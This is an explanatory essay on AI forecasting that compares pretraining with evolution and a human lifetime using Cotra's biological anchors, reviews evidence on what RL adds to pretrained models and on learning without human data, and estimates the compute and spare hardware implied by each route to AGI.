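A baby's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while a language model starts as a network of random numbers. Some researchers therefore think of pretraining as the model's replacement for evolution. If they are right, much of the gap in data between models and people is unsurprising, because the model's training data covers its equivalent of evolution as well as childhood, while the person's data covers only childhood. Companies would also be getting evolution's results with a tiny fraction of the 10^41 FLOP in the evolution anchor.

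Pretraining on human text partly stands in for evolution. It gives a model a starting point from which it can learn by trial and error, which a randomly initialized network can hardly do with language. But much of what a model learns in pretraining is knowledge, which people acquire during their lives rather than from their genes.

### Karpathy's and Amodei's comparisons

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, called pretraining "crappy evolution" in an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He gave the example of a zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes of being born. It has no time to learn this, so evolution must have built the ability in. Karpathy said that nobody knows how to rerun evolution for a machine, but that training a model to imitate internet documents is practical and gives it enough built-in knowledge and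 intelligence for RL to work on.

Years before large language models were available, Karpathy worked at OpenAI on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse, without pretraining on text. An agent that starts by pressing keys at random almost never finishes a task, so it almost never gets a reward to learn from. Companies now start from a language model when they train agents for the same kind of work, and they have much more success.

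Amodei made a more cautious comparison, telling Patel in 2026 that pretraining and RL both fall somewhere between human evolution and human learning. A baby's brain already has regions connected to particular inputs and outputs, but an untrained model's parameters have no such structure, so training has to supply some of what humans get from evolution as well as some of what they learn in childhood. He placed a model's learning within a session between the learning people do over years and the learning they do on the spot.

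That is probably more accurate than Karpathy's phrase, but harder to use in a forecast. If pretraining is part evolution and part childhood, a forecaster has to estimate the share of each before comparing pretraining compute with either anchor.

### What human text saves

Evolution and pretraining are both outer loops, slow processes that produce something that learns faster. Evolution found everything by trial and error, while pretraining uses text by people whose brains had already evolved and who had spent years learning. To predict the next line of a proof or a repair manual, a model has to learn some of what the writer knew, which it can do without repeating the search that led to that knowledge.

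The model's training compute doesn't include the compute used in that search. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At about one word per second, a good typing speed, people would need roughly 10^13 seconds to type that much, and their brains would do about 10^28 FLOP in that time. This leaves out everything the writers had to learn first. At the other extreme, if each of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived had done a full lifetime's computation, the total would be 10^35 FLOP.

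| Process | Computation |
|---|---|
| Training DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Largest known training run | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Brain activity while typing DeepSeek-V3's training text | about 10^28 FLOP |
| Brain activity of everyone who has ever lived | at most about 10^35 FLOP |
| Evolution anchor | 10^41 FLOP |

If pretraining at today's scale replaced all of evolution's search, it would use about 14 orders of magnitude less computation. That reduction isn't absurd, since Shulman and Bostrom thought engineers might save that much just by avoiding evolution's waste, even without human text to learn from.

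However, pretraining can replace only the parts of evolution's search whose results show up in text. People write about what they know and how they reasoned, but they can't describe how their synapses changed as they learned, because they don't know.

### What the genome contains

Patel put a related objection to Karpathy. Whatever evolution passes on has to fit into the genome, which is very small. It has about three billion letters, and each is one of four chemicals, which takes two bits to record, for a total of about 750 megabytes. The neocortex has more than 100 trillion synapses, or about 17,000 for every bit in the genome, so the genome can't specify the strength of each connection. By comparison, Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters, which take up about 140 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each.

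Patel concluded that evolution provides an algorithm for finding knowledge, while pretraining provides the knowledge itself. Karpathy largely agreed, but replied that pretraining also develops internal circuits for spotting and continuing patterns, which let the model learn within a session. These circuits, rather than the facts, resemble what evolution gave us. Karpathy suspects that the facts hold models back, because models rely on memory and do badly when a task is unlike anything on the internet. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep what he calls a "cognitive core".

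Byrnes had already proposed a different comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), using a program that learns to play Pac-Man:

| Person | Machine |
|---|---|
| Genome | The code that engineers write to train and run the program |
| Learning over a lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained program |

Evolution isn't in the table because engineers fill its role when they write the code. Pretraining then corresponds to a childhood, so it should be compared with the lifetime anchor, and the amount of data it takes can't be justified by treating it as a substitute for evolution. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* also compares pretraining to growing up.

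Some biologists dislike comparing the genome to code. Mitchell and Cheney (2024) argue in *The Genomic Code* that words like "blueprint" and "program" miss how indirectly genes affect an organism's form. They prefer to call the genome a generative model, roughly a compressed description from which development produces the organism. This makes no difference to Byrnes's argument about size, since 750 megabytes can't hold an adult's knowledge under either description. It may matter for engineering, because a genome that works so indirectly could be harder to replace with ordinary code.

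Byrnes expects people to write the learning algorithm themselves. He argues that automated search is best at finding programs that are very complicated but take little compute to run, such as one that recognizes trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run and rest on a few simple principles, and people invented all the well-known ones. The transformer, the network design behind language models, fits this pattern. Karpathy compared it to a piece of cortical tissue because it can learn from sound, video or text. If Karpathy is right, engineers have already designed by hand a rough equivalent of something evolution took a very long time to produce.

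Byrnes thought his argument was weakest against a model that finishes training with a lot of knowledge and can keep extending it by itself, but he doubted that training would produce one. Suppose a model in training has to read a biology textbook and take a quiz. The more biology it has already learned, the less it gains from the ability to learn from the book, so training improves that ability less. Evolution avoided this problem because the genome is far too small to hold an adult's knowledge of the world, so each brain has to learn it. The ARC-AGI-3 results count partly against Byrnes, since models with a lot of knowledge learned unfamiliar games very quickly. But these models still can't keep adding to their knowledge for months, which is the ability Byrnes had in mind.

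### What a search for a genome would cost

Cotra's genome anchor estimates the cost of finding the learner by search, as evolution did, but with a description as compact as a genome. The model has 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, one for each byte of the human genome, and runs on 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. Since the aim is a model that learns well over long periods, each useful piece of feedback takes between 1 and 32 subjective years, or typically about 5 years (1.6 × 10^8 seconds). If the search needs one piece of feedback for each parameter, the cost is:

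10^16 FLOP per second × 1.6 × 10^8 seconds × 7.5 × 10^8 pieces of feedback ≈ 10^33 FLOP

Cotra's median is 3 × 10^33, which is over 30 million times less than the evolution anchor but still about six million times more than the largest known training run. Her usual formula, with K at 1,700, gives about 3 × 10^34. The median differs because she used a range of values for each input.

She gave this hypothesis a weight of only 10%. A normal network does 1 to 100 operations per parameter each time it runs, while a genome-sized model would have to do more than ten million per parameter every subjective second. Designing such a model would be closer to ordinary programming and would probably require researchers to understand much about how genes build a brain. There was also little evidence that gradient descent could successfully search such a compact set of possibilities.

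Cotra also applied the idea to mice, whose genome is about the same size as ours. If learning new video games took only as much training as a mouse's genome has bytes, a model that learns them as well as a person would have cost about $2 million in 2020. Nobody had built one, despite various attempts, which she counted as substantial evidence against the hypothesis. Models can do this now, but they are general language models that almost certainly have far more parameters than a genome has bytes.

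She found another reading of the genome anchor more convincing. The model could be an ordinary large network that learns mostly from quick feedback, such as predicting the next word, and the genome's size would indicate how much slow feedback it also needs. This is close to what Karpathy and Amodei describe. The compute required then depends on how well skills from short tasks carry over to long ones.

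Cotra illustrated this with a simple model. Suppose 80% of the training data gives feedback within a second, 80% of the remainder takes about ten times as long, and so on up to 32 years. The average wait is then 15 minutes. If the share at each step is 20% instead, the average wait is 4.4 years, and training takes about 150,000 times as much compute. In 2020, Cotra was very unsure which case was closer to the truth. Progress in programming and mathematics since then suggests that training on short tasks carries over well to longer ones, at least in those fields.

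### Which of evolution's gifts does a model get?

The clearest case is language and concepts, where a pretrained model has far more than a newborn. Byrnes thinks babies are born with instincts and some impressive abilities, but with no knowledge in the usual sense of a web of connected ideas.

Pretraining also gives models some ability to learn. Amodei recalled giving an early language model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, which amounts to fitting a line to the data. It wasn't very good at this, but nobody had programmed it to do so. Karpathy mentioned research in which a network trained on similar number puzzles seemed to run something like a small gradient descent internally. Pretraining can therefore produce a learning algorithm that no engineer wrote, a possibility Byrnes's table leaves out.

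Text seems to provide much less of the rest of what evolution provided. Ordinary language models don't keep what they learn in a session. Descriptions of riding a bicycle don't include the commands that go to the rider's muscles, while a zebra foal is born with something like such motor commands. In Byrnes's account of the brain, one system learns, and another, which includes instincts such as a reaction to big hairy spiders, determines what counts as a reward. A pretrained model can write as if it wanted something, but pretraining rewards it only for predicting text, and engineers add other goals later through RL. They may not need to copy much of the brain's reward system, since an AGI has no heart rate to regulate, but they do need some source of reward that works outside mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

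### Can RL do without pretraining?

RL on its own can work very well in games. AlphaZero began with random moves, but it played against itself, so most games had a winner and gave it something to learn from. RL is much harder to use for language. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) describes an attempt to train a new language model partly through RL, with rewards for success in a summarization game. Even though the model first had several rounds of training in next-word prediction, in four runs the reward never rose and the output soon turned into nonsense. This was one small project with one kind of reward, so it doesn't prove that the approach can't work, but it fits Karpathy's experience with web pages.

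The usual RL method for mathematics makes the reason clear. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek applied it to the pretrained DeepSeek-V3 model to produce R1-Zero. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and each solution got a reward according to whether its answer was right and its format correct. The strength and direction of the update depended on a score:

Score = (reward − average reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

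If all 16 answers in a group are wrong, scoring them for correctness does not favor any solution over another. About 93% of groups contain at least one correct answer when the model solves the problem 15.6% of the time, but only about one group in 60,000 does when it succeeds once in a million attempts. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the field, cites a formal proof that methods in this family make no progress if the model never produces a correct answer.

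DeepSeek-V3 succeeded often enough for RL to improve it. Its average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during RL. DeepSeek gave it no human examples of reasoning in this stage. As training went on, its solutions got longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches.

This is good evidence that a pretrained model can learn to reason better from the results of its own attempts. However, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, DeepSeek's pretraining data could have contained answers written by OpenAI's or other companies' models as well as ordinary human text.

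R1-Zero also needed far more practice than a person does. DeepSeek trained it for 10,400 steps with 32 problems per step, and the model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, or about 5.3 million in total. A student preparing for the same competition might work through a few thousand problems. If pretraining had given the model everything that evolution gives a child, the model should not have needed millions of attempts.

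### Does RL add anything new?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether RL takes a pretrained model well beyond what pretraining provided. They gave models many attempts at each problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The RL-trained models did better with a single attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts.

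Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to the 25 hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics questions, and found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of them. They concluded that RL made models more reliable at what they could already do, but somewhat narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Training on a stronger model's solutions did add new ways of reasoning.

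*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a small model. After RL, the model solved 29 problems it had previously got wrong, but the original version could solve all of them within 64 attempts. With much longer RL training, though, the model seemed to make modest but real improvements in reasoning.

Other experiments have found cases where RL adds to what the model learned in pretraining instead of only selecting from it, so the earlier results don't settle whether pretraining is the main source of ability. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, used RL to train a model that could search a collection of documents. Some questions needed two searches in a row, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the original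 model solved 77 and the RL version solved 81. A version trained to imitate expert solutions to the questions used in RL training solved 73.

The RL version improved only slightly on the original model. It solved five questions that the original couldn't and failed one that the original had solved. On mathematics problems, which the training hadn't covered, it gained three and lost three, so the small improvement could easily be chance. Its advantage over the imitating version is clearer. It solved nine questions that the imitating version couldn't, and failed only one that the imitating version solved. This modestly supports Silver and Sutton's view that a learner gets something from its own actions that it can't get from copying.

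*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) reports the most informative experiment, because it controlled all of the models' training data. A small network was pretrained on artificial arithmetic problems that took 2 to 10 steps, then trained with RL on problems of various lengths. RL never increased the number of 2-to-10-step problems that the network could solve in 128 attempts, though it made the network solve them more reliably. RL on problems of 11 to 14 steps, which the network could previously solve only occasionally, enabled it to solve problems it couldn't solve before, including some of up to 20 steps. These gains disappeared when the RL problems were too hard.

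This explains much of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, so RL had less to add. The review of the field similarly concludes that RL mostly selects among existing abilities on tasks where a model already succeeds, and may produce new ones near the limit of its competence. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that RL can take a model past its original limits with a suitable curriculum. In principle, a model could go a long way this way, since problems that were once out of reach become the next ones worth practicing.

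Zhang and colleagues also tested how much pretraining RL needs. They put the same kind of arithmetic in an unfamiliar setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, and varied how many simple two-step examples from that setting were in the pretraining data. When these examples made up none or 0.1% of the data, RL failed to transfer the network's skills to the new setting. When they made up 1%, it succeeded even on 20-step problems. The network had only 100 million parameters and the problems were artificial, so the percentages may not apply to a large model. But if large models behave similarly, RL may need only a little human data on each subject to get started, and most of the trillions of words in pretraining may supply knowledge that an agent might be able to gather itself.

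## Which anchor fits which route to AGI?

The lifetime anchor fits a machine whose learning algorithm is designed by people, and the evolution anchor fits one whose designers leave nearly everything to search. Pretraining followed by RL fits neither, because the model learns things from human text that a child or evolution would have to discover. An agent that starts with no human data could need almost any amount of compute between the two estimates, depending on how much its designers build in.

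Byrnes and Cotra tie their routes to amounts of compute. Neither Sutton nor Silver's company gives a figure for training compute, so matching either to an anchor means inferring from their assumptions.

### Pretraining followed by RL

The closest match for this route is Cotra's family of network hypotheses, in which gradient descent trains a large network and the compute required depends mainly on how long useful feedback takes. Human data shortens that time. In Cotra's example, developers would train a model to handle customer service calls using internet text, then transcripts of real calls, then people's ratings of its own calls. A call lasts several minutes, but much of what the model has to learn is how to produce sensible English, and it gets feedback on that with every word.

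People can also reward behavior that brings results much later. A few ratings may be enough to train a small model that predicts human approval, and developers can use that model to grade many more attempts. An agent also may not need to master the long-term part of a task. A game of Dota 2 takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI Five beat people while using a horizon of about two minutes, because its excellent fighting made up for its mediocre strategy.

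Several researchers told Cotra that learning to predict what comes next could account for most of the training compute. If they are right, her short-horizon estimate of 10^31 FLOP applies. If the model also needs a lot of practice at tasks that take hours or days, the estimate is 3 × 10^34 FLOP. If human data doesn't shorten the wait for feedback at all, the estimate is 10^38 FLOP, and pretraining has saved very little compute.

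Even the lowest of these estimates now looks high. They are all based on about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, but DeepSeek-V3 uses about 3 × 10^11 FLOP per second at human reading speed, tens of thousands of times less. Today's models are closer to the small network with quick feedback that Cotra considered the most plausible way for the lifetime hypothesis to be true. Her formula gives at most 7 × 10^25 FLOP for that network, and the largest known training run has already used several times that amount.

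If a somewhat larger run, at 10^27 FLOP, produced AGI, its compute would exactly match Cotra's median for the lifetime hypothesis, but only by coincidence. The model would have been trained on tens of thousands of lifetimes' worth of language, so its success wouldn't show that a machine can learn as much as a person does from one lifetime of experience.

### A brain-like algorithm

The lifetime anchor applies directly to Byrnes's route. With brain speeds of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s and a multiplier between 0.1 and 1, the machine would need 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP.

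Sutton's position implies the same anchor, although he starts from reinforcement learning rather than neuroscience. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that a language model learns what a person would say, whereas an intelligent agent has to learn what will happen. An agent that predicts the result of its own action can check the prediction and correct itself. A language model in ordinary use can't do this, because nothing in a conversation defines the right thing to say and the model's parameters don't change.

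Patel replied that imitation gives a model a reasonable first guess, so that RL has some successes to build on. The experiments with pretrained and untrained models support him. Sutton agreed that starting from human knowledge need not be a mistake in principle, but said it always had been in practice, because researchers became attached to the knowledge they had put in and lost to methods that made better use of growing compute.

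Sutton also denied that people learn mainly by imitation. Babies wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone showing them which muscles to use. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted this, but considered imitation a small addition to trial and error and prediction, which humans share with other animals. He thinks that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

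Sutton's route points to the lifetime anchor because he expects people to write a general algorithm that learns from one continuous stream of experience. His company's power target allows a rough check. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, his co-founder Javed says that a trillion-parameter system could run on 20 watts in five to ten years. Sutton worked backward from the usual rate of hardware improvement and concluded that it should be possible on 2,000 watts today. With the 2017-era chip that Carlsmith listed, 2,000 watts would provide about 7 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Over 32 years that comes to 7 × 10^23 FLOP, very close to the lifetime anchor. Newer chips perform several times more FLOP per watt, which would raise the total, and neither man said how long the system would need to learn.

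The squirrel example is a weak point in the argument because evolution produced the squirrel's brain. Sutton himself told Patel that no existing method reliably makes a network generalize well. He said networks that do generalize do so because researchers kept adjusting them until they did. Evolution may have solved this problem with a very long search, and if people can't solve it by design, the lifetime anchor is too low.

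Oak Lab plans to have the system solve part of the problem as it learns. Each parameter would have its own learning speed, which the system would also learn, so that new lessons don't overwrite old ones. The lab's "continual backprop" algorithm also keeps adding new units with random connections and lets training determine which are useful. Javed expects the system will have to start from scratch because it must learn how to learn as well as what to know. The first agent might therefore need more than a human lifetime of compute, but Sutton points out that later agents could start as copies of it.

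Javed objects to models that stop learning when people start using them, not to pretraining itself. A pretrained model that kept learning might satisfy him, but its compute would depend mostly on the pretraining, so the lifetime anchor would no longer estimate it well.

### What AlphaZero had that the world lacks

Board games provide the best evidence that a machine can learn without human data. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned from human games of Go before it improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself, and AlphaZero then used the same approach for chess and shogi as well as Go.

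AlphaZero began with a random network. For any position, the network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win. Before each move, the program used these estimates to search ahead through legal sequences of moves. The search usually found better moves than the network alone. DeepMind therefore trained the network to predict both the search's choices and the result of each game, which made the next search stronger. Cotra cites this method as a way to learn a long task from short steps, since each search combines many quick judgements into a better one.

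Huang and Lin report in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that removing the human games raised the program's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from about 3,700 to over 5,000. A player rated 1,300 points below an opponent should win about one game in 1,800. Some of the improvement may have come from the newer programs' different architecture.

DeepMind trained each of these programs with less compute than the lifetime anchor, though they learned only board games. According to Epoch AI's data, no training run passed 10^24 FLOP until September 2021, several years after DeepMind built the programs.

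Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, describes AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee, the most famous example of a machine going beyond human judgement. The move looked like a mistake to expert commentators, but it helped AlphaGo win. This supports Silver and Sutton's argument against relying on human ratings. But it isn't evidence against starting with human data, because that version of AlphaGo had first learned from human games.

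Three conditions made learning from nothing much easier for these programs than it would be for an agent in the open world.

AlphaZero had the exact rules of its games, so it could calculate what position would follow any move. An agent can't calculate the result of a conversation or a business decision that exactly. DeepMind's later program MuZero learned to predict the course of a game without knowing its rules. However, it still practiced in games where a computer applied the rules perfectly, and DeepMind trained it separately for each game. Patel asked Sutton whether this meant that RL can learn only one thing at a time. Sutton said DeepMind hadn't been trying to build one agent for every game, but he also said he hadn't seen good transfer between situations from any current method.

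**A clear reward.** A board game ends with a definite result, usually within a few hundred moves, and self-play always provides an opponent of about the right strength. Someone who starts a company may wait ten years to find out whether it succeeds. Sutton's solution is temporal-difference learning, in which the agent learns to predict the final outcome and treats any rise in that prediction as an immediate reward. A chess player who captures a piece becomes more confident of winning, which reinforces the move. But the agent needs some experience of outcomes before its predictions are useful. Someone also has to define success, which is far harder for a whole working life than for chess.

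**Fast, accurate simulation.** AlphaZero could play millions of games because computers can play Go much faster than people. Engineers can simulate parts of the world, but Sutton calls any simulation of it "microscopic", partly because the world contains other people's minds. Sonya Huang, one of his interviewers at Sequoia Capital, pointed out that some self-driving companies had trained mainly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers had to keep comparing the simulator with real roads and correcting it. He wants agents to learn their own simulators from experience so they can make the corrections themselves.

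Mathematics has exact rules and proofs that a computer can check, and many programming tasks come close. An agent with no human data is most likely to repeat AlphaZero's success in these fields. Most other work lacks at least one of the three conditions, and often all three.

### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver's company is betting that the approach will work far beyond games. Kahn reports the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest seed round ever in Europe. Huang and Lin, whose firm co-led the round, say its agent will learn without pretraining or imitating people. It is supposed to learn everything from basic movement to new science in "a world built to teach it". That puts Silver at odds with Sutton, at least if the world is a simulation that people design.

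Huang and Lin hope that such an agent could rediscover language, science and mathematics before going beyond them. Language is the least plausible of the three. Any learner could discover that 17 is prime, but none could work out by reasoning alone that the English word "bread" means bread. A group of agents might invent their own language, but to learn ours they would need contact with people or their writing, which Silver and Sutton's chapter on experience does allow.

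The company's compute requirement depends on how much of what evolution produced its designers can design themselves. If they can write a learning algorithm as good as a newborn's, about 10^24 FLOP might be enough. If they have to search for one but can describe it as compactly as a genome does, Cotra's estimate is 3 × 10^33 FLOP. If their search is no better than natural selection, the estimate rises to 10^41 FLOP. Known RL methods have never produced a learner as general as a newborn, so the company would need well over the lifetime anchor if it used them unchanged. NVIDIA, which is developing training infrastructure with the company, expects that the company's system may need new architectures and training algorithms.

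The size of the investment suggests which part of the range the company is betting on. At the price Cotra used for 2020, about 10^17 FLOP per dollar, $1.1 billion would buy 10^26 FLOP if the company spent it all on compute. If compute is now ten times cheaper, it would buy 10^27. The company can also get time on Britain's largest AI supercomputers through Sovereign AI (2026), a UK government fund that has invested in it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that Google will supply cloud computing. The genome estimate is three million times larger than 10^27 FLOP, and neither arrangement is likely to close that gap. Unless the company later raises vastly more money, it can succeed only if its designers find most of the learning algorithm themselves.

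### Evolving agents in simulated worlds

*On a Mission to Make First Contact with Superintelligence* (Sriramagiri, Persson and colleagues) compares Ineffable's approach to evolution, which had no earlier intelligence to imitate and used survival as its feedback. If Ineffable took that comparison literally, it would need something like the training run Cotra sketched for her long-horizon hypothesis.

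In that sketch, several copies of an agent live together in a complicated simulated world for years of subjective time. They compete and cooperate for rewards, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned the most over the whole period. The process then repeats in many different worlds. This is meant to recreate an arms race that may have made our ancestors intelligent. People who were slightly better at persuading allies or deceiving enemies had an advantage, so everyone else benefited from being cleverer too. OpenAI tried a very small version with teams of agents that played hide-and-seek. The agents developed strategies and counter-strategies that nobody had taught them.

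An agent could also work without competitors, spending a few subjective years, perhaps a few hours of real time, trying to prove a theorem or write a novel. A person could then judge the result. With or without competition, the agent would have to run far faster than a human brain, and people could supply only a tiny share of its experience.

The cost is enormous because each piece of feedback takes so long to produce. For a network with 3 × 10^14 parameters, Cotra's formula calls for about 6.5 × 10^14 pieces of feedback. If each one takes a subjective year, or about 3 × 10^7 seconds, the total is:

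10^16 FLOP per second × 3 × 10^7 seconds × 6.5 × 10^14 pieces of feedback ≈ 2 × 10^38 FLOP

That is close to her long-horizon median of 10^38. For comparison, the largest known training run used enough compute to run one agent of this size for about 1,600 subjective years.

The long-horizon estimate assumes that gradient descent can use each result well. If the search is only as efficient as natural selection, the evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP fits better. Cotra suggested that such a run might train a network 100 times larger, train a smaller one on far more experience than current trends predict, or let the network grow during training, as animals' brains did over evolutionary time.

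Much smaller agents would need less compute. Training the network Cotra imagined for learning video games, which is smaller than a mouse's brain, would take about 2 × 10^29 FLOP with year-long feedback. That is still 400 times the largest known training run, and nobody knows whether a network of that size could become generally intelligent. Researchers can test the idea with less compute by giving small agents longer and longer simulated lives and checking whether they get better at learning things outside the simulation.

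### The routes compared

Improvements in algorithms since 2020 would lower the upper figures for pretraining and the figures for both routes that rely on search.

| Route | Main assumption | Implied training compute | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining followed by RL | Human data provides a starting point and quick feedback, and skills from short tasks carry over to long ones | 10^27 to 3 × 10^34 FLOP | Much larger runs keep improving short tasks but not work that takes months |
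| A brain-like algorithm (Byrnes, and Sutton by inference) | People can design a learner about as good as a newborn's brain | 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP | Researchers reproduce the brain's learning rules at full scale, but the machine learns far less than a child from similar experience |
| RL with no human data (Ineffable Intelligence, by inference) | Designers can supply much of what evolution supplied | 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP, with funding so far for perhaps 10^26 to 10^27 | Agents master one simulated world after another but learn each new one no faster than the last |
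| Evolution in simulated worlds | Competition over long simulated lives produces general intelligence | 10^38 to 10^41 FLOP | Longer lives and larger populations make agents better inside the simulation but no better at learning outside it |

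## How much spare hardware would there be if a lifetime's compute were enough?

If someone found a learning algorithm that needed only a human lifetime's compute, the world would already have far more hardware than it takes to train one machine. Forecasters call such a surplus a hardware overhang. With a large enough overhang, people could quickly run hundreds of thousands of copies of the first successful system without building any more chips.

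There would be an enormous amount of spare hardware if training took 10^24 FLOP, but none if it took 10^27, the total after Cotra's thousandfold increase. The amount of spare hardware for running copies depends more on how much memory each copy needs than on that increase.

### What a lifetime's compute costs

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s. Training runs never get all of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% utilization, an H100 does 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s:

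10^24 FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^14 FLOP/s) = 2.5 × 10^9 seconds, or about 700,000 hours

That is 79 years on one chip, or about a year on 80 chips if the work divides well. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, a common rental price for H100s in recent years, it would cost $1.4 million to $2.1 million. Even at $10, it would cost only $7 million.

Grok 4's training run used 500 times as much compute. The largest AI data center by computing capacity is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI. Epoch AI puts its capacity at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, meaning the combined peak speed of that many H100s. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, comes second with 1,019,000. At 40% utilization, Colossus 2 does about 5.9 × 10^20 FLOP/s, or a human lifetime's compute every 28 minutes. (Nobody knows whether a single upbringing could be spread over so many chips.)

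A copy that thinks at human speed needs 10^15 FLOP/s, so the site could run about 590,000 of them. Chips often reach a smaller share of their peak speed when running a model than when training one. At 10% utilization, the site could run about 150,000 copies.

Companies worldwide had received roughly 15 million H100-equivalents by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. That would be enough to run six million copies at 40% utilization. These chips are already in use, so their owners would have to take them off other work, but they would have good reason to do so if the copies were worth more. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If the algorithm became public, many other organizations would have the hardware to use it.

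The surplus is also growing fast. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, each seven-month delay in finding the algorithm would double the number of copies the largest site could run. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar argument in 2023 for preferring AGI sooner, saying that less spare compute might make its arrival more gradual. Byrnes gives the argument little weight because he thinks the world already has far more hardware than such a machine would need.

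### What the factor of 1,000 changes

| | 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 hours at 40% utilization | 700,000 | 700 million |
| Rent at $2 to $3 an hour | $1.4 million to $2.1 million | $1.4 billion to $2.1 billion |
| Share of the largest known training run | 1/500 | 2 times |
| Time for Colossus 2 to do that much compute | 28 minutes | 20 days |
| Human-speed copies on Colossus 2 | 590,000 | 590,000 |

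At 10^27 FLOP, training would require the largest run on record and a budget that few companies have. The number of copies stays the same because the factor of 1,000 applies to training, and a machine that took a lot of compute to train may still take little to run. But running it may also take more compute. Cotra expected a model to use about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, which would cut the number of copies to 59,000. If the machine were 1,000 times less efficient than a brain at both learning and running, there would be room for only 590.

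If training takes less compute, it can be done on a smaller cluster, which can then run fewer copies of the trained system. A cluster that takes a year to do 10^24 FLOP can afterwards run only about 32 copies at human speed, because a year of work takes 1/32 of the compute of a 32-year upbringing. A cluster that takes a year to do 10^27 FLOP can run 32,000. Byrnes similarly noted that raising a person to age 20 takes about 20 times the compute of one year's work as an engineer. He cited Karnofsky's estimate that the ratio might be several hundred million for language models.

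If a lifetime's compute were enough, the team that trained the first machine might not own the hardware to run many copies. The estimates of huge numbers of copies include data centers that other companies built for language models, which the team would have to rent, buy or break into.

### Byrnes's hardware estimates

Byrnes argued in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* that, if his assumptions held, there was a more than about 25% chance that training would cost less than $10 million. At $2 to $3 an hour, $10 million now buys 5 to 7 × 10^24 FLOP, so his figure allows for several times the lifetime anchor but far less than 1,000 times.

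In 2023 Byrnes estimated the computing power needed to run a machine as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, after a few years of work on efficiency. He started with the lower part of Carlsmith's range, 10^13 to 10^14 signals arriving at synapses per second, and allowed one FLOP per signal. He considered the resulting 10^14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper limit, since a programmer who understood the brain's algorithm would not need to imitate its neurons. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, does about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, so he concluded that one would probably be enough.

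One of his illustrations is the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console whose processor ran at about 3 megahertz. Reproducing the console perfectly took a 3-gigahertz PC, 1,000 times as fast, but less faithful programs played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs. This is good evidence that exact imitation wastes a lot of computation. However, even the less faithful programs needed a processor about eight times as fast as the original, so the example doesn't show that a machine could do the brain's work with less computation than the brain.

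By 2025 Byrnes thought that one gaming card might be roughly enough for training too. He expected a brain-like machine to need 1,000 times less training compute than the language models of 2022. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the machine would need about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a fiftieth of the lifetime anchor. Training it would take about 14,000 hours on one H100 and cost $28,000 to $42,000. In practice he expected researchers to use something like ten H100s, so tens of thousands of groups around the world could do the training.

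These estimates rest on his own view of which calculations in the brain matter, and nobody can test them until somebody finds the algorithm. His training estimate is a factor of 50 below 10^24 FLOP, and his estimate for running is a factor of 10 below 10^15 FLOP/s. The hardware surplus would be large even at 10^24 FLOP, and these lower estimates would make it larger.

### From weak to very strong

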